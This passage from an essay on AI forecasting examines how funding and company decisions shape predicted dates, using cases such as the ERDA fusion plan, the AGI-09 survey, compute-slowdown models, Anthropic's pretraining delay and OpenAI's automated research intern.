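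At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, something it placed two years ahead takes 37 months, and at 90 percent it takes 27. An error of three to thirteen months over two years is very good by the standards of this field. Even *AI 2027* was too low on revenue, with $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was at around $65 billion. Nobody can yet score the boldest part of the scenario, the takeoff in 2027. The authors have since revised their dates more than once.

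### Do company leaders know more, or decide more?

The heads of AI companies did rather well in Todd's scoring. They were only a little too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months generally took six to eighteen. Most of these forecasts would fail under Mullins's rule, which allows an error of 30 percent, or less than two months on a six-month forecast. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, holds people to the exact date. Among well-known public claims, it lists one hit and four misses, one of which was Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five claims are too few to estimate a success rate. But anyone planning around AI would have been better off with a date one year too early than with one several years too late.

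One possible reason is that leaders see models before the public does and know what their companies will train next, which should help most with forecasts for the following year or so. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey also work on AI, but Portfolio notes that people at the leading companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey sampled from.

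In January 2025, for example, Hassabis said that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI solved it about twenty months after his remark. Members of the expert panel who gave AI a good chance often cited the remark, while the sceptics mostly ignored it or dismissed it as company talk. Hassabis evidently knew something about how close the problem was to being solved, and people who believed him could use that knowledge.

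Leaders also control part of what they predict. The website lists as a miss a forecast by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in 2025. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Although the forecast was wrong about the world at large, it was nearly right about the one company where Amodei could decide how people worked. Similarly, a laboratory can make a mathematical breakthrough more likely by using more computing power on it.

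Neither may matter much. *AI 2027* was written by people who don't run a laboratory, and it did about as well by relying on the fast trend. Eric Schmidt, who had long since stopped running Google, was one of the few who foresaw the breakthroughs in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". But Todd's scoring covers only 18 months, and progress was rapid throughout. People who always expect rapid progress will look good in such a period, just as the 2016 researchers looked good until someone repeated their survey.

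A fairer test would compare the leaders with senior researchers at the same companies, who see the same models but don't set the budget. Nobody seems to have scored the two groups separately. Until someone does, it seems sensible to give a leader's date the most weight when it is a year or two away and concerns something the company can do alone. Even then, the date depends on the company continuing to spend as its leader intends.

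## Making the date depend on the budget

Someone who doesn't control a project's budget can still work out what different budgets would buy and give a date for each. Nuclear fusion research is a clear example. The US government has funded it since 1951, hoping for a nearly unlimited source of electricity. By 1976 the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) was responsible for this research, and its planners had to estimate the start date of a demonstration reactor, a power station good enough to serve as a model for commercial ones.

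ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) separates two kinds of uncertainty. The programme could reduce uncertainty about physics and engineering by doing research, but it could do little about uncertainty over the country's need for fusion, its intentions and its funding, which "are finally decided by others". The planners therefore gave a date for each of five budgets, which they called Logics.

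| Logic | Demonstration reactor | Total cost, 1978 dollars | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: research at an arbitrary level | perhaps never | none given | none given |
| II: moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion | $580 million |
| III: aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $740 million |
| IV: accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion | $920 million |
| V: maximum effective effort | about 1990 | $20.1 billion | $1,550 million |

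The averages divide each total by the number of fiscal years from 1978 until the reactor starts.

Logic III, the reference case, called for a series of large tokamaks, doughnut-shaped devices in which magnetic fields hold a gas at about 100 million degrees. A test reactor would start in 1981, a bigger one in 1985, an experimental power station in 1991 and the demonstration reactor in 1998. With less money, new projects would have to wait for funds as well as for results, while more money would let the programme work on many problems at once.

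Few AI forecasts include an estimate of how strongly progress depends on funding, but these figures provide one. The total cost hardly changes between Logic II and Logic IV, so the time needed is roughly inversely proportional to the yearly budget. Spending 59 percent more each year shortens the work from 28 years to 16. It also slightly lowers the total cost, because the government pays to run the laboratories for twelve fewer years. Beyond that point, extra spending saves much less time. Logic V costs 68 percent more per year than Logic IV but finishes only three years sooner, because large machines take a certain time to build regardless of urgency.

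The date was uncertain even for a given budget. On the Logic III budget, ERDA expected a tokamak demonstration reactor in 1995 if the research went well and in 2005 if it went badly. The programme could also aim for an earlier date on the same budget by doing fewer tests and accepting more risk. To give a single date, a forecaster would also have had to judge how likely each budget was.

### The budgets that followed

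The money fell short almost immediately. According to GAO's *Fusion* (1979), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audited government programmes for Congress, the fusion managers received 7 percent less than they had requested in fiscal 1977 and 28 percent less in fiscal 1978. By 1979 the managers, now at the new Department of Energy, were telling the auditors that they would miss the Logic III milestones. They had made the deepest cuts in reactor engineering to protect physics research.

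In 1980 it looked as if the money might come after all. Congress overwhelmingly passed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which called for a 20-year, $20 billion effort to build a demonstration plant around the end of the century. President Carter signed it in October. Three months later Ronald Reagan took office and proclaimed the end of the energy crisis. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, writes that the government never implemented the Act's provisions. Stephen Dean chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, so he is hardly neutral, but the budgets support his account.

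| Fiscal year | Logic III, 1978 dollars | Actual budget | Actual budget in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | $430 million | $356 million | about $325 million |
| 1990 | $746 million | $318 million | about $160 million |
| 1995 | $1,041 million | $365 million | about $155 million |
| 1997 | $703 million | $225 million | about $90 million |

The last column is a rough conversion using consumer prices. In 1979 the programme received about three quarters of what Logic III required, but by 1997 it received only about an eighth.

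Dean is not quite right about the Act, because it also required a review of the programme every three years. One of these reviews, the Fusion Policy Advisory Committee's *Final Report* (1990), proposed a new target of a demonstration plant by 2025 and a commercial one by 2040. The reference date had moved from 22 years away in 1976 to 35 years away in 1990.

The new date also depended on the country spending about $1 billion a year on fusion over the next seven years, including military research on laser fusion. According to Dean, the committee assumed that the magnetic fusion budget would rise from $318 million in 1990 to $620 million in 1996. It was actually $244 million in 1996. Congress told the Department of Energy to stop working towards a schedule and concentrate on the underlying science. It then ordered the department to shut down the test reactor and withdraw from the international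 project that was designing the next one.

The committee had said that without the first funding increases for new facilities, fusion would remain "only a research effort without reasonably-timed energy objectives". Those increases did not come, and the department's advisers drew up a restructured programme with no target date for a demonstration plant. No such plant had been built by the end of 2025.

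### What a failed condition leaves open

ERDA claimed that a fusion reactor would run in 1998 if the programme got about $15 billion on a certain schedule. The programme didn't get the money, so the claim is untested and could have been right or wrong. 1998 and 2025 therefore shouldn't be counted as two more failed predictions about fusion. But anyone who dropped the condition, and told an electricity company in 1976 to expect fusion power in 1998, did make a failed prediction.

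The budgets that Congress approved were closest in spirit to Logic I, under which a practical fusion system might never exist. Of the five forecasts, this is the only one whose condition was more or less met, and it has held up so far. It was also by far the hardest to prove wrong, since "might never" is compatible with almost any outcome.

We can at least tell that the condition failed, because ERDA set out the required spending year by year. Ben Goertzel's forecast of three to ten years, given adequate funding, is much harder to check, because if ten years pass without a result, he can say that the funding wasn't adequate.

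People who make conditional forecasts are tempted to blame every delay on the budget, and they always can if a programme is never fully funded. Dean, for example, thinks that magnetic fusion would probably have achieved ignition (the point at which a fusion reaction keeps itself hot) by 2004 if the government had built a tokamak that it cancelled in the early 1990s. He may be right, but nobody can check, because the tokamak was never built.

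More money alone would not have removed the doubts GAO had about fusion in 1979. Parts of the research were still so basic that it was too early to assume anyone had identified all the problems. Among the known problems, radiation would wear out a reactor's inner wall in ten years or less, and work on refuelling had only recently begun. Electricity industry experts worried that the tokamak was too complicated to be economical. A working group for the White House science office thought the programme was trying to "move ahead too rapidly", nearly the opposite of the complaint that Congress was underfunding it.

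The auditors could also point to the programme's record with breakeven, the point at which a fusion reaction gives off as much energy as it takes to create. In 1973 officials expected it in the late 1970s, but in 1979 scientists expected it in the mid-1980s. The date slipped even though fusion funding in the six years to 1979 came to nearly one and a half times the total for the previous 23 years.

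Breakeven is a useful case because the programme did build the machine that was supposed to achieve it. A shortage of money pushed the test reactor's scheduled completion from June 1980 to March 1982, but the forecast of breakeven in the mid-1980s already took that delay into account. In 1990 the Fusion Policy Advisory Committee reported that the best machines had come close. The European one would have returned about 70 percent of its heating power had it run on the right fuel. After eleven years, scientists still had not reached breakeven, which they had expected to take about six.

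If all the steps in Logic III had overrun by that much, the 22 years to the demonstration reactor would have become 40, and the date would have been 2016 even with full funding. This correction is crude because it rests on a single step, and the cuts of the 1980s may have slowed the experiments too. But that part of the plan was actually tried, so the overrun is a reason to suspect that 1998 was too early.

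Other countries might have provided a fuller test, since they faced the same physics with different budgets. By 1990 Europe was spending more than the United States on magnetic fusion, and Japan about as much. Three programmes of the American size would together have had about $480 million a year in 1978 dollars. Logic III required $746 million for 1990 for the American programme alone, so no country tested what that level of funding would achieve.

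### An imaginary $100 billion a year

ERDA's planners treated money and time as nearly interchangeable, but a small group of AI researchers who considered a similar question in 2009 thought money hardly mattered.

Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, describe a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on building general AI. They asked when machines would reach four milestones:

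- passing for a human in conversation (the Turing test),
- solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil,
- doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize,
- and going beyond human intelligence.

They then asked how the dates would change if research on general AI received $100 billion a year, 20,000 times the $5 million a year that Goertzel wanted for his AI toddler. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that the answers moved by only a few years, a small change given that the median date for the Turing test was 2040.

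Many respondents thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, who don't need billions. Some expected massive funding to slow things down, because scholars would turn to making money and administration. One thought it would corrupt the field and suppress dissenting views. Another compared AI to a series of tools, each built with the previous one, and thought the tools would take time to mature even in a crash programme. Several mentioned Japan's Fifth Generation project as a well-funded effort that followed a single approach and failed. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) report in *How long until human-level AI?* that the respondents were especially sceptical of money concentrated on a few approaches. Several would have preferred modest grants to many different groups.

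Goertzel and colleagues considered these views very likely sincere, since the respondents stood to gain most from extra funding. That is a fair point, but their interests were mixed. General AI was a small field in 2009, and many of its researchers had their own unusual designs. A $100 billion programme might well have hired a respondent's colleagues to work on someone else's design.

Some copies of the questionnaire also had a typo, giving the amount as $1 billion instead of $100 billion. AI Impacts reports one result for both versions. Comparing the two groups could have helped show whether a hundredfold difference in money affected the answers, although 21 people in total were probably too few to be conclusive.

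The respondents' scepticism can be consistent with Goertzel's belief that a few million dollars would speed up his own project. The first few million pay for a team that otherwise wouldn't exist, but the team may be able to use very little of what the last few billion buy. ERDA's figures show the same pattern, with large gains from moderate increases in funding and small gains near the maximum.

Since then, companies have come close to carrying out the experiment. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was spending nearly $40 billion a year on computing, although some of that went on serving customers. Most of the industry's money went to a few companies with very similar approaches, which is roughly what the respondents had advised against. Some of the resulting AI solves famous mathematical problems, fourteen years before the date by which the median respondent expected a machine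 to pass for human in conversation.

The respondents also made their two forecasts conditional on funding. The first, 2040, assumed that funding would stay near its 2009 level. It didn't, so that forecast is as untested as ERDA's. The second, a few years earlier than 2040, assumed massive funding, which is closer to what happened, and it now looks too late. We can't tell whether the respondents underestimated the effect of money or were too pessimistic about AI in general, because nobody knows what AI would be like today on 2009 budgets.

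None of the reasons that Goertzel and colleagues report is about computing power. The respondents seem to have imagined the money going to people and institutions, and they may have been right about that kind of spending. Progress took more money for computers than Moravec had expected anyone to spend, and the respondents didn't mention computers as a use for the money.

### When computing grows half as fast

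*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (November 2025) comes closest to doing for AI what ERDA did for fusion. It relates the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, to computing power instead of money.

In the model, companies use some of their computing power to train AI systems and some to run experiments that lead to better algorithms, which get more out of each unit of training. New ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, in which case experiments have to keep growing for algorithms to improve at a steady pace.

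The time horizon of OpenAI's models and the computing power it used for research and training both grew exponentially up to 2025, at nearly the same rate. If both grew steadily, a given percentage increase in computing power must have kept buying the same percentage increase in time horizon. Supposing that this continues,

*future growth in time horizon = future growth in computing × (past growth in time horizon ÷ past growth in computing)*

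Halving the growth rate of computing power therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If a company's computing power has been growing fivefold a year, then at half that rate it grows fivefold every two years, or about 2.2-fold a year. The company still buys far more computing power each year than the year before, so halving the growth rate is very different from halving the budget.

For example, going from tasks of 8 hours, a working day, to tasks of 167 hours, a working month, is about a 21-fold increase, or 4.4 doublings. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months while computing power grows fivefold a year.

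| Growth in computing per year | Time per doubling | From 8 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 4 months | 18 months |
| 2.2-fold (half the growth rate) | 8 months | 35 months |
| 1.5-fold (flat spending, cheaper chips) | 16 months | 70 months |

The last row includes only the growth that Epoch AI attributes to cheaper chips. On these assumptions, a company that stopped increasing its spending would need nearly six years to make progress that would otherwise take a year and a half. Four months per doubling is fast. The average from 2019 to 2025 was seven months, which would make the first two rows 31 and 61 months.

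The delay is larger for longer tasks and higher success rates, because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If OpenAI's spending follows its own forecast, AI reaches an 80 percent success rate on month-long tasks seven years later than the old trend implies, and a 50 percent success rate four years later.

The evidence for a constant return on computing power is decent but thin. It comes from two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share much the same training methods. In both families, ten times the training computing power made the time horizon roughly 2.8 times as long. Returns showed signs of levelling off among the largest models. Allowing for this increases the delay that a slowdown causes for week-long tasks, at a 50 percent success rate, from two years to seven.

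The model also assumes that AI will not speed up its own research enough for progress to stop depending on computing power. In its basic version, the supply of researchers never limits progress, so adding people, or AI that does their work, makes no difference. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips.

A second version, which includes OpenAI's staff, gives similar results: halving the growth of computing power slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. But this version gives researchers about two thirds of the weight in producing better algorithms, and experiments only one third. That makes the basic assumption look rather less safe, because AI that can do a researcher's job could contribute a lot to better algorithms.

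By the same numbers, if growth in computing power slowed from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year, research labour, including AI's contribution, would have to grow by an extra factor of about five every year to compensate. If AI doubled researchers' output once, which is the top of the range for added value in METR's survey, that would make up for about five months of the slowdown. To offset the rest, AI would have to keep multiplying research effort each year.

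We can't yet tell whether the model is right about a slowdown in AI progress. In the spending forecast it uses, OpenAI's computing power grows at close to the old rate until about 2028, so until then the model predicts almost the same progress as extending the trend. If companies keep raising their spending as fast after 2028, the forecast slowdown in spending growth won't happen, and the model's later dates will remain untested.

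## When those who pay or decide change course

The people who pay for AI research have changed their minds several times, sometimes partly because of researchers' forecasts. In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded much of the university research on AI in Britain, asked James Lighthill, a mathematician who specialized in fluid dynamics, for an outsider's opinion of the field. In his 1973 report, he approved of work on automating particular jobs and on modelling the brain, but thought little of the research in between, such as general-purpose robots. Programs that handled toy problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities they had to search grew explosively.

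Lighthill also mentioned forecasts that scientists had sent him, though he didn't believe them. Some of the scientists thought the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence, and that machines might surpass people by 2000. The council cut its support sharply, and serious AI research survived at only a few British universities.

He was right about the dates, though one could argue that the cuts helped make him right. American laboratories had far more money and didn't produce an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s either, so the British researchers would probably not have met the forecast even if their funding had continued.

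### The American turn to applied work

From the 1960s to the 1990s, most American support for AI came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, sometimes called ARPA). The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes how generous the early terms were. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one DARPA project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. Allen Newell, who ran a similar group at Carnegie Tech, recalled that nothing like it had been "in our wildest imaginings". For ten to fifteen years, the leading researchers could work with little regard for immediate uses.

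In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required defence research to have a direct connection to a military purpose. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, traces the tightening of AI funding to the Vietnam War, which led people to question defence funding in general. George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, pressed AI researchers for applications. Skinner presents him rather kindly, as a mediator between the Pentagon and researchers who preferred to follow their own ideas.

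The researchers had expected open-ended support to continue, but the agency now expected systems that the armed forces could use. This change could make good work look like failure. The Stanford Research Institute's robot, Shakey, led to lasting advances in planning and machine vision, but the National Research Council notes that the laboratory drew substantial criticism once the agency's expectations changed.

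Meeting a target didn't guarantee more funding. Between 1971 and 1976, DARPA spent about $15 million on developing programs that understand speech. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy handled the required vocabulary of about 1,000 words, yet DARPA didn't start another large speech programme until 1984. A forecaster who predicted Harpy's performance correctly could still have been wrong about the next eight years by assuming that the funding would continue.

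Nobody has a good estimate of how much the shift delayed AI as a whole. Shrinking budgets contributed to the stall in computing power that Moravec complained about. But Skinner considers the 1970s an immensely fruitful time for the field, and funding for applied work often went to the same people as before.

### Japan's plan and 30,000 rules

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build computers that would reason by logic and converse in ordinary language. The ministry spent roughly $400 million. Its researchers built working parallel computers, but these didn't converse, and cheap general-purpose machines caught up with the specialised hardware. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

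The Japanese plan led to more spending abroad than at home. Britain responded with the £350 million Alvey programme, only a decade after Lighthill's report. In the United States, supporters used the Japanese threat to lobby Congress for the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which DARPA spent about an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Many people doubted at the time that the Japanese project would achieve much, according to Gwern Branwen's *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the American programme. Branwen sums up the politics with the saying that "funding comes from the threat".

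DARPA wanted to advance chips, parallel computers, robot vehicles and AI software together, so that each would help the others. The AI part depended on expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules people have written after questioning specialists. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA promised systems with 30,000 rules that would apply 12,000 a second.

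The speed was the easier half. An earlier medical system, MYCIN, had taken twenty person-years to produce 475 rules. At that rate,

*30,000 rules × 20 person-years ÷ 475 rules ≈ 1,260 person-years*

DARPA knew that rule-writing had to become much faster, and hired the companies IntelliCorp and Teknowledge to develop general-purpose tools for it. By 1987, four years into the programme, the manager Jacob Schwartz was about to end both contracts. The fast hardware had arrived, but large rule systems ran into the same explosion of possibilities that Lighthill had described. Nobody found a practical way to write down everything a human specialist knows.

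Roland and Shiman organise their history around the managers who ran the programme. Gwern thinks this gets the causes wrong, because expert systems and robot vehicles failed over technical problems that no manager could have solved. The vehicles were slow and easily confused by small changes in the scenery, and the computers of the time could barely process low-resolution, black-and-white images. In Gwern's view, an agency such as DARPA is too small compared with the world's research spending to make a technology work before its time. It does best by "surfing", or funding whatever has just become possible.

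This could easily become an excuse, since anyone can say that a failed project came too early, just as Goertzel could say that his was underfunded. Here the evidence is better than usual, because one of the two missing ingredients, computing speed, did arrive. Computers became many times faster than DARPA had promised, and expert systems still didn't become generally intelligent. More funding in 1987 would probably have produced systems with more rules that were just as disappointing.

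Funding did help the parts of the programme that were ready. DARPA paid for many of the designs that made parallel computing a lasting success. A logistics planner called DART reportedly saved the military more money during the first Gulf War than the whole initiative had cost. Even the unsuccessful robot vehicles were forerunners of those in the DARPA races that started today's self-driving car industry. A forecaster in 1983 who expected the money to produce useful robot vehicles would have been right that they would come, but would have expected them about thirty years too early.

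Gwern's argument also depends on the funder being small. That was true of DARPA in the 1980s, but it isn't obviously true of companies that each spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing for AI. Their decisions can change the resources available to the whole field.

### Why a six-week delay might cost three days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's head announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies need to slow down enough to develop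 AI safely.

A passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* calls the delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026) reported the next day, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, that in the AI Futures Project's model the delay makes dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

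Six weeks is the delay to one training run, while the other figure is the delay to what AI can eventually do. Lifland's main explanation for the difference is that Anthropic is continuing its research and development. Its staff can keep testing ideas on smaller models, improving models they have already trained and preparing a better run for January.

A delay that stopped all progress for six weeks would move the date by 42 days. A loss of two to three days would mean the company gave up only 5 to 7 percent of the progress it would otherwise have made in that time. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports a note to the essay in which Amodei also expects smaller-scale research to make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it. The two sides therefore disagree about how much research can be done without the big run, and neither has published data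 from inside Anthropic that would settle it.

Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. Those moves could also slow the company down, but the figure of two to three days covers only the pretraining delay.

OpenAI had a similar experience earlier in the year. KultureGeek's *OpenAI affirme disposer d'un stagiaire de recherche automatisé* reports that the company cut its Astra models' share of its AI chips by 59.2 percent in a week because of concern about their hacking abilities. Much of that computing power went to other models. Anyone who looked only at Astra would have seen a sharp slowdown, even though the company was still using most of its chips.

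Outsiders can't easily check such pauses. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It also found the delay listed among the risks to investors in the prospectus the company had filed on 26 October, before selling its shares. The article is very suspicious of Anthropic but accepts that something was delayed, since a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. That makes the prospectus better evidence than the essay, though neither shows how much progress the company gave up.

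### What changes if everyone slows down

A wait repeated for each new model delays progress by much more than a single wait. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran these waits through the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126, more than twice the length of the wait in both cases.

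The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to one model after another. It is still modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland gets similar results with two milestones, the automation of AI research and the later automation of nearly all white-collar work.

| What companies do | What arrives later | Modelled delay |
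|---|---|---|
| Postpone one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| Wait 14 days with each new model | Automated AI research | 2 weeks |
| | Nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| Wait 60 to 90 days with each new model | Automated AI research | 2 months |
| | Nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Limit capabilities research to 15% of computing | Rapid self-improvement of AI | 1 year |

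The last row comes from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They argue that a real slowdown has to reduce an input to AI development, such as computing power or labour, or make companies use those inputs less efficiently. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power to make AI more capable. They would cap this share at 15 percent from January 2027 and have the company use the rest to serve customers and do safety research.

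A rough calculation shows why that might cause a delay of about a year. Cutting the share from 64 to 15 percent divides the computing power for such research by 4.3. If the company's total computing power grows fivefold a year, the capped share takes about eleven months to provide as much as the uncapped share did at the start. The calculation leaves out researchers and any help they get from AI, so its close agreement with Larsen and Dean's figure is partly luck.

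The cap would delay progress less if only one company adopted it. Suppose the leading company stops completely for six weeks and a rival is three weeks behind. The rival reaches the next milestone first, three weeks later than the leader would have. If both stop for six weeks, the milestone comes six weeks late.

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* describes how a company that holds back can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. OpenAI's safety framework allows it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Still, OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks over Astra, so competition discourages a company from pausing alone but doesn't make it impossible.

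In a coordinated slowdown, companies need to be able to verify each other's compliance. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but that other limits would be better, because developers could deliberately build a very capable model that scores badly. Pachocki also acknowledges that such a limit misses progress made outside pretraining, which is also why Anthropic's delay may set the company back so little. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log what their chips are doing and let an independent auditor check the records.

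American coordination would affect China too, though people disagree about how. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. It therefore predicts that the United States would keep a lead through a moderate slowdown. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that weaker American models would give Chinese companies less to copy.

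But a lead of 13 or 14 months would barely cover the one-year delay from Larsen and Dean's cap, and Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years. A delay that long would probably require an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project has proposed one that would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Semafor's *View* likens the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put humanity first.

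If nothing slows AI development, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to automated AI research by the end of 2028. He adds in *Quickly, There's No Time* that collective action would delay this. The 2040 date depends on a policy agreement, so it doesn't contradict the earlier one. Someone who thinks the agreement has almost no chance can accept both dates and plan for the earlier one.

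### OpenAI's dates for an automated researcher

Some dates for human-level AI come from people who can fund the work needed to meet them. Such a date may be a target the speaker means to work towards rather than a prediction of what they expect. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what the speaker would do if progress were too slow to meet the date. A forecaster would change the date, but a manager with a target might hire more people or buy more chips.

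The Apollo programme shows what a funded target can achieve. President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing before 1970, Congress paid for it, and NASA landed astronauts there in 1969. The American fusion programme also had a target, set in law, but never received the money to meet it. The targets alone would have given a forecaster little help in judging which one would be met.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that it was "plausible" the company would have an automated intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman also called these goals the "core thrust of our research program", which makes them targets, even though "plausible" sounds like a cautious prediction.

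OpenAI met the first goal on time, an intern that it defines as a system able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports company figures showing that OpenAI's AI agents did less work in June, measured in hours, than its human researchers. By mid-August the agents did 3.1 working days of work for every eight hours of human work.

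Those hours count the activity of many agents running at once, so they don't mean that OpenAI has the equivalent of three extra researchers for each one it employs. KultureGeek notes that the published figures count code and experiments, among other things, but don't directly count discoveries or improvements that ended up in a model. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. "Intern" seems a fair description of this, but the word is loose enough to cover a wide range of abilities.

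OpenAI controlled much of what decided the outcome. By mid-August, the median researcher using coding agents used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth. An outsider who judged the technology correctly in October 2025 could still have got the date wrong because they didn't know how much OpenAI was willing to spend. The company also decided what counted as an intern and whether it had one.

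Its success is decent evidence that OpenAI can plan a year ahead when it has the money, but weaker evidence that the company will meet its March 2028 date. A researcher has to notice which problems matter, choose a method and decide what to do after an ambiguous result, and the agents still rarely did high-level planning. OpenAI can buy more experiments, but if the agents can't judge which ones to run, nobody knows how much spending would fix that. The company also says it doesn't know how to achieve fully self-improving AI safely, so it might have to choose between meeting that date and being cautious.

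### Moore's law as a schedule

Moore's law is the best-known forecast that became a plan. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and expected this to continue for ten years. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. From the 1990s the chip industry published roadmaps that set out when each generation of chips should arrive and which technical problems had to be solved first.

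This helped because no company makes a chip alone. A manufacturer needs new optical equipment, purer chemicals and customers with designs ready for the next generation, and each supplier has to invest years ahead. A common date let them all prepare together. A company that planned for slower progress risked falling behind its competitors, so companies that believed the forecast had a reason to meet it. Moore came to regard his forecast as more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

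Gwern disagrees, writing in *ARPA and SCI* that "people don't matter to something like Moore's law". Moravec's price data partly support this. Computers had been improving at a similar pace for about twenty years before Moore published anything, so the roadmaps can't have caused that earlier progress. They also couldn't sustain the pace indefinitely, and the industry stopped issuing its international roadmap in 2016 as shrinking transistors further became harder and more expensive. The schedule probably helped companies achieve what was physically possible, but it would have failed much sooner if it had required a doubling every month.

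Extrapolating a trend that depends on companies' spending means assuming that they will keep to their plans. This is usually safe for a year or two, because they have already ordered the equipment, but much less safe for forecasts that extend beyond their spending commitments.

### Dates meant to influence somebody

Experts who don't control a budget may still hope to influence the people who do. Governments use foresight surveys to help choose which research to fund. A scientist who says a breakthrough is five years away makes the field look like a good investment, while one who says forty may lose funding to other fields. Brandes (2009), in *The UK Technology Foresight Programme*, raises the problem of strategic answers in the survey of experts behind the British government's programme.

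Such answers can look the same as honest optimism in the data. Either could explain why the top experts in Tichy's surveys were so hopeful. Buehler's students show that people can be too optimistic without a motive, but the students had no grants at stake, so their results don't rule out a motive among Tichy's experts.

People seeking funding don't always have an incentive to predict early dates. If an expert says industry will solve a problem within two years, a government may conclude it needn't pay at all. The most useful forecast for someone seeking money is near enough to be exciting but far enough away to need support. The old cluster of forecasts at 15 to 25 years would fit that incentive, but it would also fit honest uncertainty.

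Official documents have the same problem. Roland and Shiman asked people who had worked on Strategic Computing to name one document from the programme that they could take at face value. According to Gwern, they found the question intriguing but couldn't think of any. They said every document distorted reality somehow, always for some greater good.

Hassabis has been unusually open in saying that his urgent language about AI is partly meant to spur action. He may still believe his dates, just as a doctor who stresses how serious an illness is so that the patient takes the medicine may be right about the illness. But his tone is poor evidence of how sure he is, so a specific date with a stated probability is more informative than another remark that AI is coming soon.

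What a forecaster wants people to do also matters. A company that persuades investors that human-level AI is near gets money that may bring it nearer. If a warning persuades governments to slow AI down, human-level AI doesn't arrive by the predicted date. The AI Futures Project wants such a slowdown. It published a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2027, and then a plan to delay it until 2040. If governments adopted the plan and it worked, the original scenario would look like a bad forecast to anyone who forgot that the project had tried to prevent it.

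## Stating a forecast and revising it

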